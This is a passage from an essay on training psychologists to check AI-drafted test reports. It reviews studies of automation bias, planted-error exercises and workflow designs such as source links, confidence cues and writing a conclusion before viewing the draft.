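Perle and colleagues used the results to build a model for choosing what to learn. Clinicians first specify the technology and how and where they will use it, then study the topics that apply. For AI, these include data security and bias. In an earlier American Board of Professional Psychology article, *The Growing Need for a Psychologist’s Technological Competence* (2024), Perle and Jennifer Cecilione Herbst offer psychologists a checklist of twelve topics, from crisis planning to billing, but it doesn't include comparing a tool's output with the patient's data. DeRight and Puente more directly address checking AI output. They give neuropsychologists a decision tree and guidelines for responsible use that stress clinical oversight, and they specifically cover report-writing tools.

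Australia has gone furthest in making digital skills an examinable requirement. The Psychology Board of Australia's *Professional competencies for psychologists* (2024) puts more emphasis on digital competence than before, and its requirements took effect on 1 December 2025. The national psychology exam has covered the updated competencies since February 2026, and supervisors assess trainees by methods that include observing them and reviewing their documents. The Board attributes the change to the growing use of digital technology in general, so a trainee could presumably meet the requirement without ever checking an AI draft.

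### The AI-literacy duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires organizations to train people who use AI, but lawmakers have weakened that duty. Article 4 used to require organizations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. During negotiations on the amendments, the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to make this voluntary, while Parliament wanted a more prescriptive rule. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the compromise as a binding obligation of means, which requires effort but no particular result. Organizations must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee any individual's level, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The change took effect on 27 July 2026,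 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

The duty applies to providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and sell them under their own name, and to deployers, who use them professionally. A hospital, a school authority and a psychologist in private practice can all be deployers. The Act also covers companies and clinicians outside the EU if the AI system's output is used there. But the duty concerns "staff and other persons" who use AI on the deployer's behalf, so on a literal reading it doesn't require a psychologist who works alone to train anyone.

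A clinic must take into account what its staff already know, the context in which they will use the AI system and the people on whom they will use it. A general webinar on chatbots would meet this requirement poorly if the staff use software that drafts reports on children's test results. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge needed for "an informed deployment of AI systems" and for awareness of their risks, but Article 4 does not require a clinic to find out whether its psychologists can spot a false sentence. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and it could include an exercise that checks this skill.

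### Six competencies

The following six competencies combine what professional bodies ask for with what it takes to check a draft like Elena's. No professional body has published them as a set.

**Psychometric judgement** means knowing what conclusions a score can support. A clinician who has it reads the validity indicators first, allows for measurement error and knows how often healthy people get low scores. An examiner can test it with a sentence like the one on Elena's depression score. A good candidate removes the interpretation and explains why the score doesn't count, while a weak one only corrects the label.

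**Tracing claims to their sources** is the skill Novak teaches most directly. His students keep a table that lists each AI claim, its source, the type of source and whether they judge that the source supports the claim. His sources are mostly publications, but the same table works for a psychologist, whose sources are in the patient's file. The judgement of support matters most, because a document can exist without supporting the sentence. For example, a draft may state that "school records show long-standing attention problems" when the school report in the file mentions only slow reading. In a test, the candidate gets twenty sentences and, for each one, must point to the supporting line or write "none". Several of the unsupported sentences should refer to real documents in the file.

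**Integrating findings with the person's history and culture** is harder to examine because the findings often have more than one defensible reading. Suppose a 40-year-old man scores 79 on a verbal test, and the AI draft attributes this to a lifelong weakness in verbal ability. He moved to the country at 25 and took the test in his second language. A good clinician asks which language he went to school in and whether the test's comparison group included people like him, and leaves the cause open if the answers don't settle it. An examiner can prepare two versions of this file with identical scores, changing only the history so that in one the man grew up speaking the language of the test. A student who writes the same conclusion for both isn't using the history.

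**Knowing how language models fail** should help a clinician decide which parts of a draft to check most carefully. The examiner can show a student the source data and the software's sample report, and ask which false statements the draft is most likely to contain. A student who understands how these models fail will predict, for instance, that the draft might wrongly repeat a symptom from the sample report.

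Novak also has students run the same prompt in several AI systems, varying details such as the patient's race, age or sex. If the recommendations shift in ways the evidence doesn't justify, the students have found a bias. A psychology teacher could do this with an invented file, which avoids sending a real patient's data to several companies. Novak suggests that looking for consensus across systems may also help reduce bias. I would be wary of relying on consensus for facts about a patient, because models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake.

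To notice his own over-trust, a clinician needs a record of what he thought before he saw the AI draft. Say a student answers 25 questions about a case and gets 20 right. He then reads a draft that contradicts five of his correct answers, and he gives up three of them. His final report alone would not show whether he never knew those three answers or abandoned them after reading the draft. The draft should also be right on some questions he got wrong, because otherwise a student who never changes his mind would get a perfect score for resisting over-trust. In daily work, doing this well includes noticing that one hasn't opened the score file for the last several reports, and going back to it.

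**Recording what was checked and changed** lets the next clinician see how far to rely on the report. For Elena, the note could be this short:

> The clinician compared the AI draft with the score sheet, questionnaire profile and interview notes. She removed the interpretation of depression because the questionnaire answers were inconsistent, and the statement about childhood ADHD because the patient reports no earlier diagnosis. She also removed the statement about impairment, corrected the processing speed percentile, and added the validity result, the high average scores and the change at work in March. The cause of the patient's reduced productivity has not been established.

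To test this skill, the examiner gives the note, the draft and the file to a second clinician, who should be able to find the reason for every important change. A note that says only "Reviewed and approved" would fail because it gives no reasons.

| Competency | What professional bodies already ask for | What the task adds |
|---|---|---|
| Psychometric judgement | Interpretation that takes the limits of a test into account (APA ethics code) | Applying this to a text someone else produced |
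| Tracing claims | Verifying accuracy (Australian Psychological Society) | Finding support for every sentence in the file |
| History and culture | Attention to personal and cultural circumstances (APA ethics code) | Noticing what a fluent draft left out |
| How models fail | Knowing a tool's limitations (Clinton and colleagues) | Predicting which sentences are most likely to be false |
| Over-trust | Awareness of automation bias (Clinton and colleagues) | Measuring it in oneself |
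| Recording | Identifying AI-written content (Australian Psychological Society) | Noting which sources one compared and what one changed |

### A course on checking

Perle and colleagues recommend that students first learn about a technology in class, then practise in role play and simulation, and finally use it under supervision with real patients. A course on checking could fill the simulation stage. Medical educators have proposed that learners work with a mix of correct and intentionally flawed AI outputs, and their idea is the core of the course. It could proceed like this:

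1. The student receives an invented patient's scores, interview notes and earlier records, and writes a short interpretation without AI. He also lists what any report on this person must contain. The teacher collects both before anyone sees a draft.
2. The teacher hands out an AI draft on the same patient. The student compares it with his own text and goes back to the file wherever they differ. Sometimes the draft will be right, and he should learn to accept that too.
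3. The student gets drafts on new patients. Some are sound and others contain planted errors, and he doesn't know which are which.
4. He decides for each sentence whether to keep, change or delete it, and names the source data behind the decision. Keeping a true sentence because "it sounds right" counts as a mistake, since the same habit will let a false one through.
5. The teacher reveals the errors straight away, along with the true sentences the student wrongly rejected. The next case then concentrates on whatever he missed.

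The teacher can also use the first step to see what kind of help a student needs. A student who misreads the failed validity scale in his own interpretation has a gap in psychometrics that more lessons about AI won't close. If he reads the scale correctly on his own but then accepts a draft that ignores it, he is trusting the AI too much.

A practical station would work well for the final exam. In the stations medical schools use, each candidate performs one task in front of an examiner. APAC (2025), Australia's accreditation council for psychology courses, reports that course providers there have discussed short versions of these stations. A candidate could have fifteen minutes to check a one-page draft against a score sheet and two pages of notes. The examiner's presence matters because a student at home could ask another AI system to do the checking.

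### Planting errors well

Practice drafts should vary in how many errors they contain, with some containing none, and students shouldn't know how many to expect. If every draft contains exactly one error, students learn to stop reading once they have found it. Some errors should be omissions, and some should come from real AI drafts, because a false sentence written by a teacher may stand out in style. As models improve, simple slips such as wrong percentiles will probably become rarer, so a growing share of the exercises should be about unsupported conclusions.

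Experts also need to agree that a planted error is an error. The psychiatrists who read GPT-4's reports on the same ten people disagreed widely about how many errors those reports contained. Two psychologists should therefore check each draft independently before students see it. Any sentence they disagree about should be discussed in class and left out of the exam.

Scoring should also account for how clinicians handle correct sentences. Suppose a set of drafts has 120 sentences, of which 12 are wrong. Anna flags 60 sentences and catches all 12 errors, but she also flags 48 of the 108 correct sentences. Ben flags 14 and catches 10 errors, so he flags only four correct sentences. If Anna checks everything she flags against the file, her reports will be accurate but take longer. If she deletes everything she flags, they will lose 48 correct sentences. The course should therefore score the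 corrected reports as well as the flags.

An exam also needs many planted errors to distinguish good checkers from poor ones. Suppose the pass mark is 70%, a good checker catches 80% of errors and a poor one catches 60%. With 10 planted errors of equal difficulty, about 12% of good checkers would fail by chance and about 38% of poor ones would pass. With 40 errors, these figures fall to about 4% and 13%. Forty errors won't fit into one short station, so an examiner would have to combine results from several cases.

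All the patients should be invented, and the drafts should stay outside the clinic's record system. Otherwise a planted childhood diagnosis could end up in a real patient's file.

Perle and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole course with a well-known four-level model, which covers what trainees think of the training, what they learn, how they behave at work and how the organization changes. Here, evaluators would ask whether students liked the course, find more errors in new drafts and open the score file in ordinary practice, and whether fewer false statements reach the record. A course can do well on the first two levels and fail on the others, so whether any course succeeds on all four has to be tested.

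### Knowing about AI and finding errors

One objection to training is that general AI literacy has too little to do with checking a report. A psychologist can learn what a language model is, why it invents things and which privacy rules apply, answer every quiz question correctly, and still sign the paragraph about Elena without checking the childhood diagnosis against the notes. Someone who has never heard the word "hallucination" may look through those notes and find that she denied it.

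The objection is right about general courses, including much of the training that professional bodies and the AI Act now call for. It applies less to practice in checking drafts against files, because students are doing the task itself with invented patients. Some knowledge about AI is still useful in such a course, such as why a student shouldn't check a draft by generating a second one. But he can learn this in half an hour, and it won't help him judge whether a score of 86 is at the 8th percentile.

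A clinic with three hours for training would do better to spend half an hour on how the software fails and the rest on checking drafts like those its own staff sign. General courses will still be tempting because one recorded lecture can serve a thousand clinicians, while exercises with planted errors need invented files, expert agreement on the errors and someone to give feedback.

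## The case for learning to interpret tests without AI first

A student on the course just described can reject the sentence about Elena's depression score only if he already knows that inconsistent answers make the score meaningless. Some educators, most of them in medicine, doubt that trainees will ever learn such things if AI writes their drafts from the start, so they want trainees to work without AI first and see AI drafts later.

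The main argument for learning to interpret tests without AI first is that clinicians can check only interpretations they could have worked out themselves. A trainee who starts with AI drafts reads plenty of interpretations but gets very little practice making them. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t let AI steal your first thought*, fear that doctors who always let AI go first will end up "fluent in editing but less practised in reasoning from scratch".

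### How far the argument holds

The argument is false if taken literally, because people can check some answers they couldn't have produced. Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that it equals 89 × 97. Parts of a test report can be checked in the same way. A trainee who could never have written Elena's report could still look up the percentile for a score of 86, or search the interview notes for a childhood diagnosis.

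Other parts of checking take the same thinking as writing the interpretation. The trainee can't judge whether slow processing accounts for Elena's trouble at work without thinking of other explanations, which the draft doesn't list. He won't notice that a draft leaves out that the ten-year-old took the reading test without glasses unless he knows that the score depends on whether the child could see the page. So the argument for learning to interpret without AI first holds for checking conclusions and finding omissions.

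Writing is also a way of learning to reason. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026), an editorial about software that listens to a patient's visit and writes the note, describes note-writing as a productive struggle. It reports educators' worry that AI will remove "desirable difficulties", which slow practice down but make the learning last. It also cites early evidence that people who write with a language model may remember less of the text and find it harder to reproduce. Supervisors can also learn little from a polished AI report about what the trainee understood.

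### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

Deskilling means losing an ability by leaving the task to a machine. A psychologist who interpreted test batteries for fifteen years and then spent five years approving AI drafts may no longer remember how common a 32-point gap is. Never-skilling means never acquiring the ability. *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, from Aquifer, which produces teaching material for medical schools, makes the same distinction between "cognitive deskilling" and missing out on skilling.

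A trainee can also learn the software's errors as facts. Suppose the software calls every T score above 60 "elevated", although the manual's cut-off is 65. After forty drafts, the trainee believes that the cut-off is 60 and will approve the next draft that uses it. *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology*, a review of how students use AI explanations, warns that an unreliable explanation can leave a student with a misleading mental framework, into which he fits whatever he learns next.

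A supervisor can't tell from a bad unaided report alone which of these has happened. Reports the clinician wrote before using AI would show whether she once had the ability. If a trainee's mistakes match those in the drafts he has read, he probably learned them there. The remedies also differ. A deskilled psychologist may need only a refresher, while the trainee with the wrong cut-off has to unlearn something he feels sure of.

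### What wrong AI advice does to novices

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct experiment on novices. It was a randomized trial with 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but had not begun their main hospital placements. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group of 37 saw no explanations, another saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw plausible but misleading ones, which often led from true premises to a false conclusion. Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, using an early version of the paper that the journal had not yet edited. The third column below comes from multiplying his figures.

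| Explanations | Correct answers | Chose the wrong option that the misleading text promoted (about) | Mean confidence, 3-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 64% | 1.92 |

The researchers measured accuracy directly, and only confidence was self-reported. Both correct and misleading explanations made students more confident. With correct explanations, students were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With misleading ones, they were about equally confident either way, so they could no longer use their confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

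Guessing among five options, a common number in this exam, gives 20%. The students without explanations scored 21%, so they probably knew almost none of the answers and had nothing to check an explanation against. That fits the argument for unaided learning, but it also makes the trial an extreme case, because a psychology trainee who has passed a course in testing would know more than these students did.

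The correct explanations raised students' scores by only two percentage points, while the misleading ones increased the share of answers going to the promoted wrong option by about 44 points. Simple trust in the AI doesn't explain this difference, because it should have made the correct explanations raise scores much more. The misleading texts may have pointed more plainly to one option, since the researchers wrote them to persuade. Persuasiveness clearly mattered, as 82% of students chose the promoted wrong answer on the most persuasive items and 42% did on the less persuasive ones. Every explanation in the third group was also wrong, whereas a real tool would mix good and bad ones.

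The trial had no experienced clinicians to compare with the students. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians, all diagnosing skin conditions with AI help. The AI's written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Xu's explanation, in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and compares the AI's text with it, while a non-expert uses that text to form an opinion.

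This is good evidence that expertise protects against bad explanations. It is weaker evidence about how trainees should acquire that expertise, because lay people are not trainees and nobody in the experiment learned with AI from the start. Physicians, like lay people, still did worse with a wrong AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view.

Junior clinicians may also hesitate to question AI because of their rank. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, 17 of 22 participants raised the danger of AI errors that sound confident. One consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question" such an answer. A trainee psychologist whose clinic has paid for the software may feel equally unable to question it, even after reading the score sheet correctly.

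### Students who used AI during training

Two studies followed students who worked with AI on clinical tasks. Neither found the harm the argument predicts, but both have weaknesses that keep them from refuting the argument.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, surveyed 450 senior medical students in China, of whom 372 completed all three questionnaires over 12 months. The students used AI diagnostic tools on hospital placements, supervised by experienced doctors. Those who participated more actively in AI-assisted diagnosis at the start reported better critical thinking a year later. After the researchers adjusted for earlier scores, a one standard deviation increase in participation was associated with an increase of about 0.24 standard deviations in critical thinking.

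All three main measures (participation, AI literacy and critical thinking) were self-reported. Students rated statements such as "I systematically evaluate the evidence before reaching diagnostic conclusions", but nobody tested whether they did. The participation questionnaire included questions about how far students critically evaluated AI recommendations, so a student with a high opinion of his own judgement would score well on both participation and critical thinking. The study had no group without AI, and most students presumably improve during a year on the wards anyway.

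The paper's central claim, that AI literacy explains part of the link, also rests on inconsistent figures. In a model of this kind, the indirect effect should be roughly the product of its two steps, 0.341 × 0.289, or 0.099, but the paper reports 0.142. It also reports that 38% of the total effect of 0.237 passes through AI literacy, but 0.142 would be 60%. Yang and colleagues themselves warn against assuming the same benefits without supervision.

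In the other study, from Yale, all 104 first-year students wrote their own note on a practice patient after an exam (Talwalkar et al., 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes*). Of these, 47 volunteered to read an AI note on the same encounter and then revise their own. Senior students who didn't know which notes had involved AI rated ten parts of each.

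Scores on nine of the ten parts hardly changed. On the tenth, the statement of the patient's main complaint, the average fell from 69 to 60 out of 100. In that part, only 17% of the AI notes gave the symptom's duration, and some students presumably shortened their own sentence to match. With ten comparisons and a p value of 0.05, the drop could be due to chance, but it looks like a small omission error.

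Raters, rather than the students, judged the notes. Of the students, 55% agreed that the AI note left out important details, and 21% agreed that regular use might reduce their ability to learn to write a good note. The order of work matters most here. Every student wrote a note before seeing the AI note, and the researchers suggest that this may be why the AI note did so little harm. They can't confirm this without a group that started from the AI note, which is how clinics use these tools.

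### Three ways to put the view into practice

A training programme could require a fixed number of unaided reports, such as ten that a supervisor has passed, before it allows any AI. This rule is easy to understand and administer, but slow and quick learners would get access after the same number of reports. Chen and colleagues would make access depend on demonstrated competence instead. A supervisor watches how the trainee documents cases and then makes an entrustment decision, a judgement that the trainee can now do the task independently. They cite a Johns Hopkins pilot with internal medicine residents. The pilot's leaders also want residents to show basic note-writing competence before they use AI scribes.

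A second option is to allow AI for wording but not for interpretation. In *AI in psychoeducational assessment*, Farmer and colleagues (2025) surveyed school psychologists who use AI at work. According to a summary on a psychology ethics blog, they consider AI acceptable for drafting, editing and improving clarity, but problematic for interpreting test scores or deciding on a classification. According to the same summary, nobody has validated AI for diagnostic and eligibility decisions. Trainees have a further reason to do the interpretation themselves, since it is the part they most need to practise.

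The boundary is less clear than it sounds. Suppose a trainee writes, "The gap between Elena's scores is large, but such gaps also occur in people without a disorder," and asks the software to make it clearer. It returns, "Elena shows a significant gap between her verbal ability and her processing speed." The new sentence reads well but omits the caution, and a reader may take "significant" to mean that something is wrong with her. Recommendations cross the boundary too. Recommending extra time in exams, for example, assumes that slow processing is the problem. Two thirds of those in the survey who used AI for reports had it generate some recommendations. Still, an edit is easier to check than a full draft because the trainee can compare it with his own sentence.

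A programme can also widen access as competence grows. The stages below are one possible arrangement, not a tested one.

| What AI may do | What the trainee shows before moving on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Sound unaided reports on several kinds of referral |
| Reword paragraphs he has finished | Edited sentences that keep their original meaning |
| Draft a report after he has written his own interpretation | Corrected drafts in which he has found the errors and kept his own correct findings |
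| Draft a report before he has written anything | An occasional unaided report, for as long as he practises |

The last requirement guards against deskilling, which a single test at the start of a career can't do. The third stage applies the lesson of the dermatology experiment. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* mentions the same idea for software design, where users would have to commit to an initial hypothesis before seeing the AI's output. Medical teachers already use this sequence in class. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, for instance, students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot.

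### The reply: trainees will use AI anyway

Opponents of an AI-free period first point out that many students already use AI. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* describes an Austrian survey of 438 students in which 80% had used it for their studies or assignments. Such widespread use would make a ban hard to enforce, though the review cautions that figures like these don't show impaired reasoning. A trainee who pastes scores into a chatbot at home gets the same draft as he would at the clinic, but has no supervisor to discuss it with and may compromise the patient's privacy.

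Shielding trainees from AI may also leave them unprepared. Talwalkar and colleagues write that keeping students away from technology they will almost certainly meet in practice "may be pedagogically unsound". A psychologist who sees her first AI draft the week after she qualifies will make her first mistakes with it when nobody is reviewing her work. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* argues that medical education should teach an appropriate degree of reliance on AI rather than complete avoidance. In *AI Use or Non-use by First-Year Medical Students*, the students themselves asked for lasting instruction in AI.

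AI can also help students who struggle. At Yale, 9 of the 12 students with the weakest notes improved after they saw the AI version. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI corrected 4.1% of inexperienced residents' diagnoses and introduced errors into 1.5%. Of the three readers, the one who had missed the most fractures improved most at finding them. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than either students without one or the model alone. A supervisor who withholds such help has to justify the less accurate diagnoses to patients.

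The evidence that weak students gain most is weaker than it looks. At Yale, 8 of the 12 students with the best notes got worse. If luck affects each rating, the lowest scores will tend to rise on a second rating and the highest to fall, whether or not AI helps anyone. Yang and colleagues' results point in the other direction, since the link from AI use through AI literacy to critical thinking was weaker among students with little experience of technology (0.096, compared with 0.178). The figures from the fracture and rheumatology studies describe how well people did while using AI, and a student can give better answers with that help all year without getting any better at working alone.

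The objection about patients is easy to answer, because trainees can do their unaided work on invented cases, or on real ones that a supervisor interprets separately before anything enters the record. The objection about timing is harder to answer. It applies to a programme that bans AI until graduation, but not to one that introduces AI drafts halfway through, while the trainee still has a supervisor.

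### How much unaided practice is enough

These studies can't establish how much unaided practice trainees need first. To find out, researchers would have to start some trainees on AI drafts and others on unaided reports, then test both groups later, both without AI and on drafts containing errors. None of the studies did this, and none involved trainees interpreting a psychological test battery.

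If a programme sets a number anyway, a short run of good reports proves little. A trainee who makes a serious error in one of every four unaided reports, on average, would still have a nearly 6% chance (0.75^10) of writing ten in a row without one. Thirty clean reports would be much better evidence, because the same trainee would manage that less than once in 5,000 attempts. But writing thirty unaided reports could take up much of a training placement.

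The mix of cases matters as much as the number. A supervisor who has seen a trainee write ten good reports on children who read slowly still knows little about how that trainee would interpret a stroke patient's memory tests. The supervisor might therefore let the trainee use AI drafts for reading referrals but not yet for stroke referrals.

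## The case for changing the workflow instead of relying on vigilance

A psychologist can know how to check an AI draft and still not do it. If only one draft in fifty contains a serious error, he will usually find nothing, and most people would start to skim. Training could make him better at finding errors, but he would still find nothing in most drafts.

Some people therefore want to change the workflow so that less depends on the clinician's attention. The software would make some checking unavoidable and direct the clinician to the sentences that most need it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, gives this view some support. It found that their final judgements moved towards an AI system's predictions whether or not the system was accurate, and that time pressure strengthened this effect. More experienced pathologists seemed to trust their own judgement more. A clinic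 can change what its staff see on the screen, and in what order, more easily than it can make them more experienced.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with AI, sorts most remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. Others help people judge how reliable the AI is by showing explanations or signs of how certain it is.

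### A traffic light for AI advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a cue about reliability in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial posted as a preprint. Seventy-two physicians each worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case. The researchers put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations. One group saw the recommendations with the warning cue, and the control group saw them without it. Reviewers who didn't know the group assignments then scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

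The cue had two parts. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation came with a numeric rating and a coloured light, both based on three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy figure, orange if it was above it but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the accuracy figure were 85%, for example, confidence scores of 95, 80 and 65 would average 80 and produce a red light, while 100, 95 and 90 would average 95 and produce an orange one.

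Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The cue probably helped, but the true gain could range from barely noticeable to large. The score combined the diagnoses a physician considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so 7.6 points is not a count of errors avoided. The same physicians saw both parts of the cue, so the trial did not measure their separate effects. The accuracy figure may help by itself, since Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warning people about the risk of AI error made them less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

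To take part in the trial, physicians in both groups needed at least 10 hours of instruction in using a language model, including practice in evaluating its output. The result therefore supports adding a cue for people who already have some training. Because the trial didn't compare the cue with training, it doesn't show which one a clinic should buy if it can afford only one. The result also suggests that such training leaves room for improvement, as did a 2025 trial in which AI-trained physicians still followed wrong advice.

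The light also fails when the models share an error. The three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also wrote the advice. If each rater independently misses 20% of false statements, all three miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But if a shared weakness makes all three miss the same 10%, at least 10% get past them, and adding a fourth similar model may not help. The trial may also have overstated how well the light works, because the researchers planted the errors, and a model might detect a planted error more easily than one it tends to make itself.

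The sentence about Elena's supposed childhood diagnosis of ADHD could get a green light, since it fits her scores and the rest of the paragraph. The raters would be unlikely to catch it without her interview notes. A report on a test battery would also need a separate light for each claim. The reminder at the top would need an accuracy figure for interpreting whole batteries, which nobody has established.

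### What explanations add

Many people hoped that explanations would protect clinicians from bad AI advice by letting them see when the basis for a prediction was wrong. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested this with clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI predictions.

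Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Biased AI predictions cut this to 61.7%. When the predictions came with explanations marking the parts of the X-ray the model had used, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some explanations showed plainly that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Two thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that an AI model could be biased in this way, which may be why they didn't recognize the problem.

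Later results with marked images are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Marking the relevant areas as well raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

Language models give written explanations, which are closer to what a psychologist would read. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each received 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others got GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

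| Format of the advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the advice when both diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did better overall, but they followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation (last column). Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it only gave a diagnosis. The step-by-step format was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally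 right or wrong, they found no significant effect of the explanations.

The ranked list shows a risk for report software. A list of five explanations can look complete, so a reader may not look for a sixth. If a draft offered five psychological reasons for Elena's trouble at work, her psychologist might choose the best of them and forget to consider the colleague who left in March.

### Writing a conclusion before seeing the draft

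Report software could show the psychologist the scores and notes but hold back the AI draft until he has written a few lines. He would note whether the results are valid, what the main findings are, what best explains them and what the report must mention. The software would save his lines and then open the draft beside them.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers straight away, and others saw them only after recording their own. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on the task.

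Answering before seeing the AI's advice therefore makes people less likely to follow it, whether it is good or bad. The AI in this experiment was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its advice immediately did marginally better overall, even though they accepted more of its mistakes. People can still learn from AI after committing to an answer. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked their diagnoses first and became more accurate after using the chatbot.

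A larger trial with physicians gives little reason to prefer having either the AI or the physician go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. They scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians went first, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians using it. Physicians in such a trial gain by following the AI, so it can't show how well judging the case first protects them from a bad draft.

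In the trial, physicians who went first pasted their diagnoses into the system along with the case. Although the model had been instructed to disregard them, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Report software should therefore generate the draft without access to the psychologist's conclusion. Otherwise, the draft may repeat the psychologist's mistake and seem to confirm it.

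For a test battery, the psychologist could also use his lines as a list for catching omissions, though neither trial measured this benefit. Writing them would probably take him longer than answering first took the radiologists, since a few lines on a whole battery require more thought than marking findings on an X-ray.

### Linking each sentence to the file

With source links, the psychologist points at a sentence in the draft and the software highlights the line in the file that supports it. For "her childhood diagnosis of ADHD", it would highlight either nothing or the interview note in which Elena said she had no earlier diagnoses. Either way, he would have good reason to doubt the sentence.

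Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested such links with 20 people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council. Participants read GPT-4's summaries of doctors' notes and answered questions that they could get right only by noticing where the summary and the note disagreed. With links, 28 of 40 answers were correct (70%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without. Participants also answered faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. Yet they were about equally confident in both conditions, so readers without links had little sense of how many of their answers were wrong.

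The difference is very large, but the questions led readers to the faulty passages. A psychologist with a three-page draft would get no such hint and would have to decide which links to follow. The participants were also lay readers, who had more trouble with the original notes than a psychologist has with his own.

A language model also made the links. Of 159 links that medical experts checked, 12 were incorrect and 18 connected passages that only roughly matched. At that rate, a draft with 60 linked sentences would have four or five incorrect links. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link can make a false claim look well supported, and that links may discourage people from reading the whole source.

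Their design could also help readers find omissions. When the reader holds down a key, the software highlights every passage in the source that has a counterpart in the summary. Whatever stays unmarked is missing from the summary. In Elena's file, the note about March would stay unmarked. The researchers didn't test whether readers find omissions this way, but it would be easy to try.

### Letting software insert the scores

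A language model doesn't have to write the numbers in a report. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had models write placeholders for values, which ordinary software then filled in from a table. For Elena's report, the model might write "Her processing speed score was SPEED_SCORE, at the SPEED_PERCENTILE percentile", and the software would fill in 86 and 18th. If the table was right, the draft could not have placed her at the 8th percentile.

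The model can still choose the wrong placeholder. If it put Elena's working memory score where her processing speed score belonged, the report would give 88 instead of 86, and few readers would notice. In the study's summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of the placeholders were correct.

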